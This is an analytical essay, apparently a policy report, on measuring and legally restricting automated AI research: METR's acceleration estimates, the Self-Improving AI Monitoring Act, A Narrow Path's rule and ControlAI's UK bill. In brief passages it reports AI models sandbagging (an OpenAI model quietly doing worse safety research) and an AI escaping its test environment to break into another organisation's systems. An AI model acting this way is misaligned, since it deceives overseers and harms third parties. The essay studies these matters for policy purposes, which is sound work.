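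Epoch studies AI but does not train frontier models, and an AI that falls short as an Epoch employee may still speed up a laboratory a great deal. METR's measurements of progress at Anthropic suggest that this is happening. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate that includes other companies' models is lower, at 1.4. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

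A threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so the data cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. The company and its reviewers have already disagreed about this. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had access to an unredacted version and calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. If the threshold had been a criminal limit, the case would have depended on that difference of 0.03. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

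Anthropic then changed its position. On 10 November, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published its safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one judgement is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction.

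A capability clause is hard to apply to this combination, because it forbids a system with a certain property and no system here had that property. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" more than from any model alone, which suggests that such cases will be the norm. If the measure is progress, the law would have to regulate the company and how it works, because banning a model's weights would not be enough.

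Another weakness of progress tests is that benchmark scores show faster improvement only after the research that caused it is over. Anthropic told investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and added in November that this had already happened. Anthropic's policy lets it count acceleration it expects, which gives an earlier warning. But a regulator prosecuting on that basis would have to prove a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

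Task tests avoid most of these difficulties. An outside body can run one on a single model before release and get a result in days, and models from two laboratories can take the same test. But the tests go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. One reason is cost. To know how hard a week-long task is, testers have to pay skilled people to spend a week on it.

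### Who runs the test

Developers normally want high scores because they help sell models. A legal limit would give developers a reason to want low scores for models near the threshold, and they could get those scores by putting little effort into eliciting the models' abilities.

A model may also lower its own score by holding back. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This weakens any legal test that treats a low score as proof of inability, though it does not mean that models hide their skill at AI research in general. Testers could not tell from the score alone whether a model had failed or had held back, and a developer that relied on the score in good faith might unknowingly hold a prohibited system.

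Independent testing would help counter the developer's incentives, but self-improvement has had less of it than other dangers. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological risk, cyberattacks and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from a model that is superhuman at narrower tasks, as many already are. Both criticisms seem fair, and the lack of a clear distinction would be a serious problem in court.

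A law could instead put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Beijing scientists proposed. OpenAI has already reasoned this way about cyberattacks. Based on test results and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level, without waiting for proof that it had. This rule handles hidden ability well, but a strict version might prohibit models that are far from replacing a research team, since Anthropic had trouble ruling out its own AI research threshold as early as February.

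Company records are probably better evidence of a model's research ability than test scores, because a model that underperforms on a test may still leave signs of its ability in months of real work. Google uses its own progress in AI research as evidence of whether its models have crossed the research thresholds. It does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, whereas an outsider might put much more effort into getting a model to help with a cyberattack than Google's own testers would.

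The drawback is that the company owns the records. In METR's 11-week study, Anthropic decided what METR could publish. The study needed only about two and a half full-time staff, which a government could easily afford, and a regulator with legal powers could demand the records and keep them confidential. It could use a cheap task test to decide which companies to examine, then look at their records before deciding whether any had crossed a limit.

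### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would take a first step in this direction. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180 and gives its status as introduced, so it is not law. The bill would give new duties to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under agreements with their developers.

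The 20 August draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would have NIST track trends in AI capabilities, including the capability "to autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" other AI systems. Every evaluation of a frontier model before release would have to cover that capability. NIST could sign a testing agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to build the model under test.

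The bill gives three examples of what NIST could request:

- any measure of AI's role in the work that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much AI did without human review
- the method behind that estimate

Under the first of these, Anthropic could submit its estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work, and OpenAI could submit its figures on the use of agents. The two would not be comparable, because the bill does not prescribe a common measure. The estimate of work done without human review may be more useful, because it is closer to what legislators would need for a rule that depends on human approval, and companies do not usually publish it. NIST would still have to decide what counts as review, such as whether glancing at a thousand lines of code is enough.

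The bill contains no threshold, penalty or power to stop a project. Its sponsors argue that the government has no reliable way to track how fast these abilities are growing inside companies, or to notice a sudden leap, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a statement from Rep. George Whitesides' office. They cite an AI system that escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's systems, which no federal agency had foreseen. They also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

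Measuring acceleration before forbidding anything makes sense when the best available estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8. It also gives companies little reason to score badly, since nothing happens to a developer whose model does well. The bill's main weakness is that its conditions bind NIST and not the developers. It doesn't require companies to sign a testing agreement, so one that did not want to disclose how much of its research AI was doing could refuse. NIST would then lose the chance to test that company's models before release.

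## A Narrow Path's rule against AIs improving AIs

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), a plan from ControlAI, proposes measures to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It includes limits on how developers use AI, which do not require a test of what each model can do.

The plan has three phases. Countries would first create laws and regulators to prevent superintelligence, then build international institutions so that rivalry between states did not undo those laws, and finally develop the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control. The rule against AIs improving AIs belongs to the first phase. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti explained that the 20-year figure was partly meant to make the authors ask whether their measures would hold for that long, instead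 of settling for measures that seemed likely to help a little.

*Note 1* (2024), a blog post criticising the plan, lists the four safety conditions of the first phase. The first is "No AIs improving AIs". The others forbid AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, "unbounded" AIs (roughly, those whose developers cannot show in advance what the AI will be able to do) and AIs that reach a superhuman level at general tasks. Miotti considers the rule on improvement necessary because AIs that improve AIs could quickly undo every other limit. For example, somebody could use a permitted model to build one that exceeds the cap on general intelligence a few months later.

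The plan gives two aims for the rule, which *Note 1* quotes. One is to prevent an "unmanageable and unforeseen intelligence explosion" by keeping the feedback loop slow enough for people to supervise. The other is to stop a "motivated actor" from using AI to break through the safety limits on AI development.

### The title and the policy

A Narrow Path would prohibit AIs from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". This is narrower than the policy's title, which taken alone would forbid an AI even to correct a spelling mistake in a researcher's training program. AIs may still write "trivial functions", and researchers may use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to correct typos. A language model that trains itself by optimising its own parameters would break the rule.

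This rule is an activity clause, so a developer could own a model able to design its successor and comply by giving it other work. It applies whatever the outcome, because "research or development" includes experiments that fail. The plan's condition on breaking out, by contrast, concerns what an AI is "capable of", so A Narrow Path uses both kinds of clause in one list.

An activity clause does nothing about a stolen model, even a capable one, but the condition on unbounded AIs partly fills this gap by requiring developers to show that a system lacks dangerous abilities, or at least will not use them. Miotti gives the example of a model that only reads cancer scans, whose developer can be fairly confident that it will not improve itself. A developer could not be as confident about a general coding model, so the plan might prohibit it under this condition even if the developer never used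 it for AI research.

A Narrow Path narrows the rule further by applying it only to "found systems", its term for AIs that come from mathematical optimisation instead of human-written code. Every large language model is a found system, since a training program sets its weights. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the danger lies in one such system improving another at machine speed, when people understand neither of them well. Under the rule, people may still improve AIs themselves, and handwritten programs may still optimise other handwritten programs.

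ControlAI later restated the rule in a short policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Under the brief's wording, AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", "particularly those not directly ...". The brief drops the words "major role", and with them the exemption for correcting typos. The original rule covered only found systems, but the word "particularly" extends it to other systems while keeping found systems the main concern. The brief lists the rule under "prohibited capabilities", although the rule describes conduct and the brief introduces the same list as "behaviours".

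| Version | Which AIs it restricts | What they may contribute | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | All | Nothing | Activity |
| 2024 policy | Found systems | Anything short of a major role | Activity |
| Later brief | All, "particularly" found systems | Nothing | Activity, but listed as a capability |

The brief is a summary for politicians, so its differences from the plan are probably due to loose drafting and not a change of policy. ControlAI's later wording in the UK bill is more exact. Still, a legislator who read only the brief would think the plan's rule is much stricter than it is.

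The brief also proposes that a regulator could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke the rule, delete its AI systems and even pursue it under criminal law. The UK version, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, has the same rule but omits the sentence on penalties. Neither version specifies a fault element, so an engineer who honestly thought a model's contribution was minor could not tell from the brief whether that belief would be a defence. In the interview, Miotti said that companies would adopt protocols against recursive self-improvement and teach their staff that it is dangerous, and that courts would settle the marginal cases.

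### Which uses of AI the rule covers

*Human-directed work.* The Beijing scientists would allow an AI to improve itself if people approved and helped. None of the three versions of ControlAI's rule has such a condition. The rule depends on how much the AI contributes, regardless of who set the goal. The case Miotti most clearly wants to prevent is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5, even though OpenAI's staff would have been directing that work throughout.

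The interviewer asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses the code to improve the company's systems. Miotti called the case interesting but did not say whether the rule would cover it. He put GPT-4 and GPT-5 at one end of a range and, at the other, an AI that transcribes a meeting about AI development, which would be lawful. In between, he said, the danger grows as people delegate more to machines they do not understand. That suggests a court should look at how closely the researcher supervised the code, but "major role" does not clearly refer to supervision. A closely supervised model could still play a major role in a program by writing most of it.

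Researchers have long used automated search to choose a model's settings, such as how large a correction it makes after each mistake in training. A simple program tries many combinations on small models and keeps the best. The rule doesn't cover this program because a person wrote it, so it is not a found system. If the rule did cover handwritten programs that improve found systems, it would forbid all training, because the training program is also one of these.

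More efficient search programs are harder to classify. They fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to predict which settings to try next. A person wrote the program, but optimisation found the numbers in the model. On a strict reading, the model is therefore a found system with a major role in improving an AI, though the method is standard and poses none of the dangers that Miotti describes.

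*Note 1* raises a different problem, which arises when a coding assistant writes the search program. It would call this a trivial function and says it should be lawful. Any competent programmer could write the program in an afternoon, but it then determines the next model's settings. "Trivial" seems to describe how hard the code is to write, while "major role" describes how much it matters, so the same twenty lines can fit both descriptions.

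*Training data.* The policy does not specifically mention AI-generated training data. Since preparing data is a large part of development, a model that wrote most of the practice problems for its successor would probably have a major role. Distillation would probably count too, because the rule does not require the improved AI to be better than the AI that improves it. Much also depends on what the AI's output is for. Miotti would allow an AI to transcribe a meeting, but if the same program transcribed a million hours of video to train a new model, it would be supplying one of the main inputs to development.

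Companies could still make and sell coding assistants, which is the rule's main advantage over a ban on capability. An insurer's programmers could use an assistant freely, and so could the staff who maintain an AI laboratory's payroll system. Using one would become unlawful only when it took on a major part of AI development. A regulator would therefore need to know which project each session served, and many sessions serve several. For example, a session spent speeding up a data-processing library might help both the payroll system and the next training run.

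Miotti said that the rule does not cover using AI to design chips, although better chips also speed up AI development. This exemption is hard to reconcile with how the rule treats software. A developer complies if its AI doubles the speed of a training run by designing a better processor, but probably breaks the rule if the AI achieves the same speedup by rewriting the training code, because the AI would then have had a major role in development.

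### Whether the rule adds protection

*Note 1* argues that the first condition, the rule against AIs improving AIs, adds little to the other three, though the note's author held this view only "semi-weakly". The other conditions already deal with AIs that escape, AIs whose abilities nobody can predict and AIs that reach a superhuman level. That leaves two threats for the first condition to address. Developers might accidentally create a dangerous model through a sudden explosion in capabilities, or malicious people might use AI to build dangerous models faster. The author calls the importance and likelihood of the first threat "fairly controversial" and thinks other measures would deal better with the second, but doesn't name them.

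The first threat is still disputed. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. People have reasons to fear AI systems more capable than themselves, and an AI able to improve itself would have similar reasons to fear the resulting system, so it might choose not to improve itself. He concludes that regulators should focus more on other risks from AI.

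This argument applies to an AI that decides whether to build a successor. In ControlAI's main example, the company decides and the AI does the work that staff assign. An AI's fear of its successor would slow that process only if the AI refused the work or did it badly. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, mostly because of AI assistance, which suggests that a loop under human direction can already have a large effect. A doubling is far from an explosion, but it makes the first threat less speculative than it was in 2024.

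Miotti's reason for the rule also answers the objection that the other conditions make it redundant. Regulators can enforce a limit on general intelligence only if they notice a model approaching it. The faster each generation improves on the last, the less warning they get, so a rule that slows improvement gives them more time to enforce the other conditions.

The critic is more convincing about malicious users. Someone who has stolen a model or downloaded its published weights can run it in private and is unlikely to obey a rule about how to use it. Keeping capable models away from such people would do more than such a rule, which is the purpose of the plan's later measures against proliferation.

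### The dispute over cost

The same critic predicted that any boundary between major and minor contributions would be "either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful". Many programmers let an AI assistant draft a function they could have written themselves more slowly, and then edit it. The plan does not specify how much time an assistant must save before its contribution becomes major. Laboratories would have a strong incentive to push for the most permissive threshold, because the rule restricts research, their main business. The critic expected them to oppose the rule so strongly that politicians would take the whole plan less seriously.

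The critic proposed a simplified plan with a smaller "safety tax", meaning the money or performance that developers give up for safety. It would centre on control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would still work if a model tried to get around them. Developers could keep using AI in their research as long as the safeguards passed. They would give up much less than under the rule, but the plan would not slow the feedback loop, and slowing it is half of what ControlAI wants from the rule.

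The critic summarised these objections in a comment on the announcement of *A Narrow Path*. Its authors replied that they had limited the rule to found systems so that it would apply to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and leave most harmless software untouched. They asked whether the rule still seemed too onerous in light of the detailed policy. In the last comment of the exchange, the critic answered that nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, run on weights found by optimisation, so the rule remained "fairly onerous".

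A Narrow Path is right that its rule would leave most uses of AI alone. ChatGPT is plainly a found system, but someone who asks it for a recipe is not improving an AI. The definition helps much less inside an AI laboratory, because the tools researchers most want to use are language models. Limiting the rule to found systems mainly protects older kinds of automation, such as handwritten search programs, which the laboratories' objection did not concern.

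### Research outside large data centres

Another commenter thought the main weakness of *A Narrow Path* was that government monitoring of large data centres does not easily stop people from finding better algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model with the same computing power, and researchers can test many of them on small models.

ControlAI's later brief would require a licence for any training run of more than 10^25 calculations and for any data centre that could perform more than 10^17 calculations per second. A data centre just below its limit would take a little over three years to complete a training run large enough to need a licence, so the two thresholds work well together against large runs. But in a single day the same unlicensed data centre could perform nearly 10^22 calculations, enough to train thousands of small test models. A company could break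 the rule by having AI agents run experiments on such models there, and then use the best algorithm in a licensed data centre, where the final run would look like the product of human research.

Miotti accepts much of this. In the interview he called computing power the best available but imperfect proxy for a model's ability, and noted that better algorithms had already produced large gains without extra computing power. He concluded that policy needs several layers. The brief therefore also applies its prohibitions to models below the licensing thresholds, which makes the secret experiments unlawful, although a regulator would still have to find them.

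Even full compliance would leave human researchers free to improve algorithms throughout the 20 years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then after four years a training run just under the licensing threshold could match one that would have needed 81 times as much compute at the start. The brief would let a board of the new regulator set the thresholds, and the board would have to keep lowering them. A rule that keeps AI out of algorithm research would at least make the thresholds go out of date more slowly.

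In June 2025 Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a short event to look for weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, which examined all six of the plan's policies. The entry found vague definitions, technically unsound policies on AI capabilities, an inequitable licensing system, too few incentives for states to sign the treaty and no planning for rare disasters. It proposed oversight starting with chip manufacturing and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. It concluded that even these changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

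The summary does not give the reasoning behind each finding, so it is hard to say how much of the criticism applies to the rule on AIs improving AIs. The proposal on chips would help a regulator find hidden experiments, because even a small data centre needs processors, and records of where those went would show where to look. The event's reviewer praised the entry for raising the problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging matters less for a rule about use than for the conditions on ability, because a regulator can check use against records of the work an AI has done.

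### How the cost has grown

When ControlAI published its plan, Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code, and laboratories could have obeyed this rule with little disruption. The plan gave trivial functions and corrected typos as examples of lawful help, and these were a fair part of what coding assistants did well. Miotti acknowledged in the interview that OpenAI and Anthropic already used their models to speed up their engineers, but losing that help would have been an inconvenience. Now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the same ban would halt most of the company's engineering until it found another way to do the work.

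The terminology has changed along with the practice. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, defines recursive self-improvement as "when AI systems help train their successors". By that definition, frontier models are now ordinarily built in the way ControlAI wanted to prevent.

By a rough estimate from METR's figures, obeying the rule would slow Anthropic's progress by about 40%. This assumes that the company's models are improving at twice the old pace and that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase, so without it they would improve at 1.2 times the old pace. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which puts the slowdown between 7% and 52%. The calculation also ignores the company's need to hire many more programmers, who would inherit a large body of code that no person had written. It is unclear whether a laboratory could keep using that code,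 since an AI had a major role in developing it.

For ControlAI, however, slower progress is the purpose of the rule. In 2024 the rule would have disrupted little because there was little automated research to stop. It would now disrupt a great deal of work and prevent much more of what A Narrow Path warns against. Some of that disruption would still serve no purpose, because much of the code that AI writes is maintenance that does little to make models more capable.

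The critic predicted that the rule would be unpopular, and it probably is among the companies, which have far more to lose than they did in 2024. Their employees' views are less clear. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July called for tools to pace AI development. They did not ask for a ban, but their call suggests that some restriction would have support inside the companies.

The growth of automated work has also made "major role" harder to apply. The plan's examples involve one assistant helping one programmer, where a court could judge from the finished code who had done most of it. Anthropic now runs tens of thousands of agents at once, many of them making small repairs. A regulator who examined each repair separately might find them all trivial, even if AI had done most of the year's development.

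## The UK bill's offence of automated AI research

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-clause draft for the UK Parliament from May 2026, would make it a crime to pursue automated AI research in the UK, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. ControlAI dropped the phrase "major role" when it drafted the bill and wrote a much longer test instead. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page.

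Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to the House of Commons on 8 September. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). A bill at this stage needs a title and a summary, but its sponsor may not have tabled a full text, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks legislation.

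The bill that Sobel presented seems close to the May draft. Its stated aim, as Stan quotes it, matches the draft's. However, UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the motion as "Artificial superintelligence", and the title that Stan gives for the bill lacks the word "Security". The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also quotes the definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". Neither change affects the offences. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says that ControlAI published the bill on 7 September. ControlAI may have made other changes before then, so the May draft's clause numbers may not all match the bill's.

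### Superintelligence and its precursors

The bill relies on ControlAI's distinction between superintelligence and its precursors. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour describe superintelligence as AI powerful enough to outsmart and outcompete humanity. Its precursors are the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing it.

Leahy and Alfour think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because they see a system nobody can control as a threat to national security as well as to the rest of humanity. But they would restrict precursors through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. The two precursors they discuss, computing power and today's AI systems, are valuable in war, science and most software work, so a country that gave them up alone would fall behind its rivals.

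The bill divides precursors into three kinds and treats each differently.

| Precursor | Meaning | What the bill names | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to developing superintelligence | Computing power | Major suppliers record who uses it |
| Skill | An ability of an AI system that suggests superintelligence is getting closer | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving it |
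| Accelerant | A scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | A crime to pursue it |

Under this scheme, the UK would ban one precursor without waiting for other countries, which is hard to reconcile with Leahy and Alfour's argument. They were writing about the United States and did not discuss automated research specifically. A ban on automated research is easier to defend than a ban on data centres, because a hospital may need computing power but does not need an AI that does AI research. But a British AI company would still fall behind foreign competitors, as Leahy and Alfour describe.

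### The research that the bill lists

Clause 6(2) lists six kinds of work that count as AI research and development. The examples are ways that laboratories already use AI or are likely to use it.

| Paragraph | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Ideas, designs, and plans for experiments and evaluations | Agents choosing which hypotheses to test |
| (b) | Building, training, testing and optimising AI systems or their parts | Rewriting training code to run faster |
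| (c) | Collecting or generating data to improve AI | Writing practice problems for another model |
| (d) | Feedback, reward and self-correction mechanisms | Designing the scoring system used in training |
| (e) | Managing or running whole research workflows | Planning a series of experiments and carrying it out |
| (f) | Designing, testing and making specialised hardware | Designing an AI chip |

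The bill's list clearly includes AI-generated training data and chip design. *A Narrow Path* left unclear whether its rule covered either, though Miotti had said it did not cover chip design.

The six items are examples joined by "or", so one kind of work can probably be enough. But the AI must do AI research "to a substantial extent", and clause 6 does not specify whether that means a substantial part of a company's whole programme, of one project or of one item on the list. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that is substantial. A single project that agents ran almost unaided would be easier to classify. The AI must also act with "material autonomy", which depends on whether a person approved the work before each important stage.

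The bill defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. This definition is wider than that of "found systems" in *A Narrow Path*. It covers a spam filter that learns from users' reports, and probably the search programs that choose a model's training settings. Under a literal reading of the bill, an email company that set out to have agents redesign its spam filter would be pursuing automated AI research.

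A court could avoid this result by relying on the general definition of an accelerant. Achieving the objective must be reasonably expected to make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible, and better spam filters would not do that. Applying this condition to each project would also protect some safety work. Testing AI systems is on the list, and the ban binds the Crown. The government's AI Security Institute therefore has no exemption if it sets out to have agents design and run its tests of frontier models. But agents that only look for dangerous behaviour would probably not bring superintelligence much closer.

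This reading is open to challenge because the bill orders a minister to name automated AI research as an accelerant. A prosecutor could argue that Parliament had thereby decided that all automated AI research meets the condition, with no exception for individual projects. The drafters could resolve this by limiting the list to research on general-purpose models.

### A ban on an objective

Clause 14 makes it an offence to "intentionally engage in activities falling within the description of an ASI precursor accelerant". But clause 6 defines an accelerant as an objective, and automated AI research as "the objective of enabling AI systems" to do the work. Since an objective isn't an activity, a court would have to decide how the two clauses connect. The most natural reading is that clause 14 forbids activities carried out in pursuit of the objective, so whether an activity is prohibited would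 depend on its aim.

The offence has the advantage of applying before anyone has built a system that can do the research. It therefore does not depend on testing what a system can do, and a team that tried and failed would still have broken the law. OpenAI would be the clearest case if it did the work in the UK, because it has publicly adopted the goal of building an automated AI researcher.

The definition is harder to apply to a laboratory that only uses such a system. Suppose a British company buys access to research agents from an American one and sets them to work on its next model. The British company's objective is a better model, and it was the American company that made the agents able to do research. The prosecution could reply that an agent can do little without data, software tools and a computing cluster, so the British company "enabled" the research by providing them. This seems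 the better argument where a company has built a whole system for running agents, but it's weaker against an engineer who types a request into a finished product.

The bill's purpose supports the wider reading, since it would be odd to outlaw the pursuit of automated research and permit the research itself. However, English courts generally resolve real doubt about a criminal offence in the defendant's favour, and the word "objective" creates some doubt. It fits a company that is still trying to automate its research better than one that has succeeded and now runs the system every day. An invented clause shows how easily the drafters could remove the problem: *A person commits an offence if they use an AI system to carry out automated AI research, or take steps to make an AI system able to do so.*

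A company that trains a general coding model without aiming to automate AI research would probably not commit the clause 14 offence, even if it knows that some customers will use the model for AI research. An objective is something a person is trying to achieve, so knowing how customers will behave does not easily amount to one. Intention can be broader in English criminal law, where a jury can sometimes find that a person intended a result because they knew it was virtually certain, even if they did not want it.

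Prosecutors would therefore have to prove what the company was trying to do. Plans and internal messages might show it, which gives companies a reason to write about "better coding" and avoid mentioning research. Conduct is harder to disguise. A developer that trained its model on thousands of AI research problems would struggle to argue that the resulting skill was an accident. Tests of research ability are more ambiguous evidence, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI call for them as a precaution in their safety frameworks.

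### The skill missing from the list

AI research is not one of the four precursor skills in clause 5, so a model could become much better at it without triggering the parts of the bill that depend on those skills. One such part lets the minister issue an emergency direction ordering a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the developer has broken no rule. The minister can do this when a precursor skill approaches a dangerous level, but a sudden jump in research ability alone would not be enough.

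Clause 13(4)(c) partly fills the gap. Under it, the minister's regulations must require developers to identify and manage abilities that are not themselves precursor skills but are likely to improve one "by reason of shared techniques, knowledge representations, or underlying competencies". Programming is an obvious example, because a model that can repair software can often find ways to break into it. Skill at choosing experiments might carry over to weapons design, which falls under dangerous technology. Regulations about these "transferable gains" could therefore cover many of the abilities an AI researcher needs.

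They would still miss the route that worries people most, in which a model that is good at AI research produces a successor that is better at hacking. The successor acquires this skill through its own training, and the first model's research ability need not improve its own hacking. On a strict reading, the successor's gain is not "by reason of shared techniques", so clause 13(4)(c) does not apply. Even where the clause does apply, a duty to "manage" an ability does not limit it, so a developer that took the required precautions could keep a model that can do AI research unaided.

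A minister could close the gap by adding AI research as a fifth precursor skill, with Parliament's approval. But clause 7 treats any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Coding is a large part of AI research, so developers who deliberately improved their coding assistants might face life imprisonment. The bill limits this risk by counting a skill only if the AI can exercise it "independently", with little meaningful human direction. However, companies are working to make coding agents more independent, so the limit might not protect developers for long. ControlAI may well have been right to address research ability by banning the activity, although this approach lacks the protection against theft that a capability clause offers.

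### Intention and recklessness

Three of the bill's four main offences carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

| Offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development (clause 7) | Intention or recklessness | Life imprisonment |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence (clause 9) | Intention | Life imprisonment |
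| Failing to take the required precautions over skills (clause 13) | None, but a reasonable excuse prevents liability | A fine set by regulations |
| Pursuing an accelerant, such as automated AI research (clause 14) | Intention | Life imprisonment |

Clause 14 does not include a recklessness offence, but it overlaps with clause 7. Under clause 7(2)(b), activities that meet the description of an accelerant count as activities designed to facilitate superintelligence. A prosecutor who can prove the clause 14 offence can therefore also charge the same person under clause 7, without showing that anyone wanted a superintelligent system.

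The other half of clause 7 covers people who act "with reckless disregard" to the risk of facilitating superintelligence. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of recklessness because it includes people who failed to give the risk due consideration, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. A developer could not escape liability by avoiding tests that might reveal a danger. The court must also consider whether the developer ignored warnings or test results.

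Recklessness could cover the general coding model that falls outside clause 14. If training makes the model much better at hacking into computer systems on its own, clause 8(2) presumes a substantial risk that the work could facilitate superintelligence, because hacking is a precursor skill. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer behaved unreasonably. Breaking the rules on precautions would establish recklessness if the breach was closely connected with the risk, unless there was evidence to the contrary. A developer that had followed every rule would have a good argument that it behaved reasonably, but the bill does not make compliance a complete defence.

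A developer whose model improved at both hacking and AI research would face the presumption because of the hacking. Improvement at AI research alone would not trigger it, even though the bill bans automated AI research outright.

Clause 7(3) rules out three defences to a charge of intentionally developing or facilitating superintelligence: that the accused meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary code, or did the work alongside research for other purposes. Anthropic's agents studied how weak models can supervise strong ones, with the aim of making AI safer, but that aim would not be a defence under this clause. A company also could not defend itself by showing that it followed its own safety framework. Excluding the third defence weakens the argument that a company was only trying to build something else.

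These exclusions do not apply to charges under clause 14, probably through an oversight. A defence lawyer might argue that Parliament meant to allow good motives as a defence there, but they are not usually a defence to a crime. A prosecutor could avoid the argument by using clause 7.

Under clause 22, employees who take part in activities that contribute to their employer's offence are treated as having committed it too. To avoid conviction under this clause, an employee must show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected that a project was unlawful and asked a manager about it would probably fail the second test if the work continued. Judges would have to consider seniority when sentencing, but the risk of conviction alone might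 make engineers leave a project of doubtful legality.

### Finding and punishing the offence

The bill gives the authorities several ways to find automated research in data centres. Large suppliers of computing power must record who uses it and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Every supplier must report any suspicion that a customer is using its computers to commit an offence. But cloud companies would often struggle to tell research agents from other software, and customers could describe their work vaguely.

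Under the bill, inspectors could examine a company's records and test its AI systems without letting the company watch. For clause 14, the records matter more than the tests, since an agent's logs can record what research it did and which decisions people made. A minister could order the company to preserve relevant data. The minister could also issue a suspension notice to stop an activity if they reasonably believed that somebody was breaking the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence.

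Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore pay up to £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each further day.

The court must also order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of models, data and equipment connected with the crime, but only if they were used in or produced by the development, training, testing or use "of an ASI system". A company that automated its research without coming close to superintelligence could argue that its models fell outside this definition, and might keep the agents that did the unlawful research.

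The bill encourages companies to report accidents by requiring the minister to create a self-reporting scheme for those that had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. A second scheme would protect whistleblowers. Both are useful because the bill's heavy penalties would otherwise give a company that discovers a breach a strong reason to hide it.

### The regulations that ministers must write

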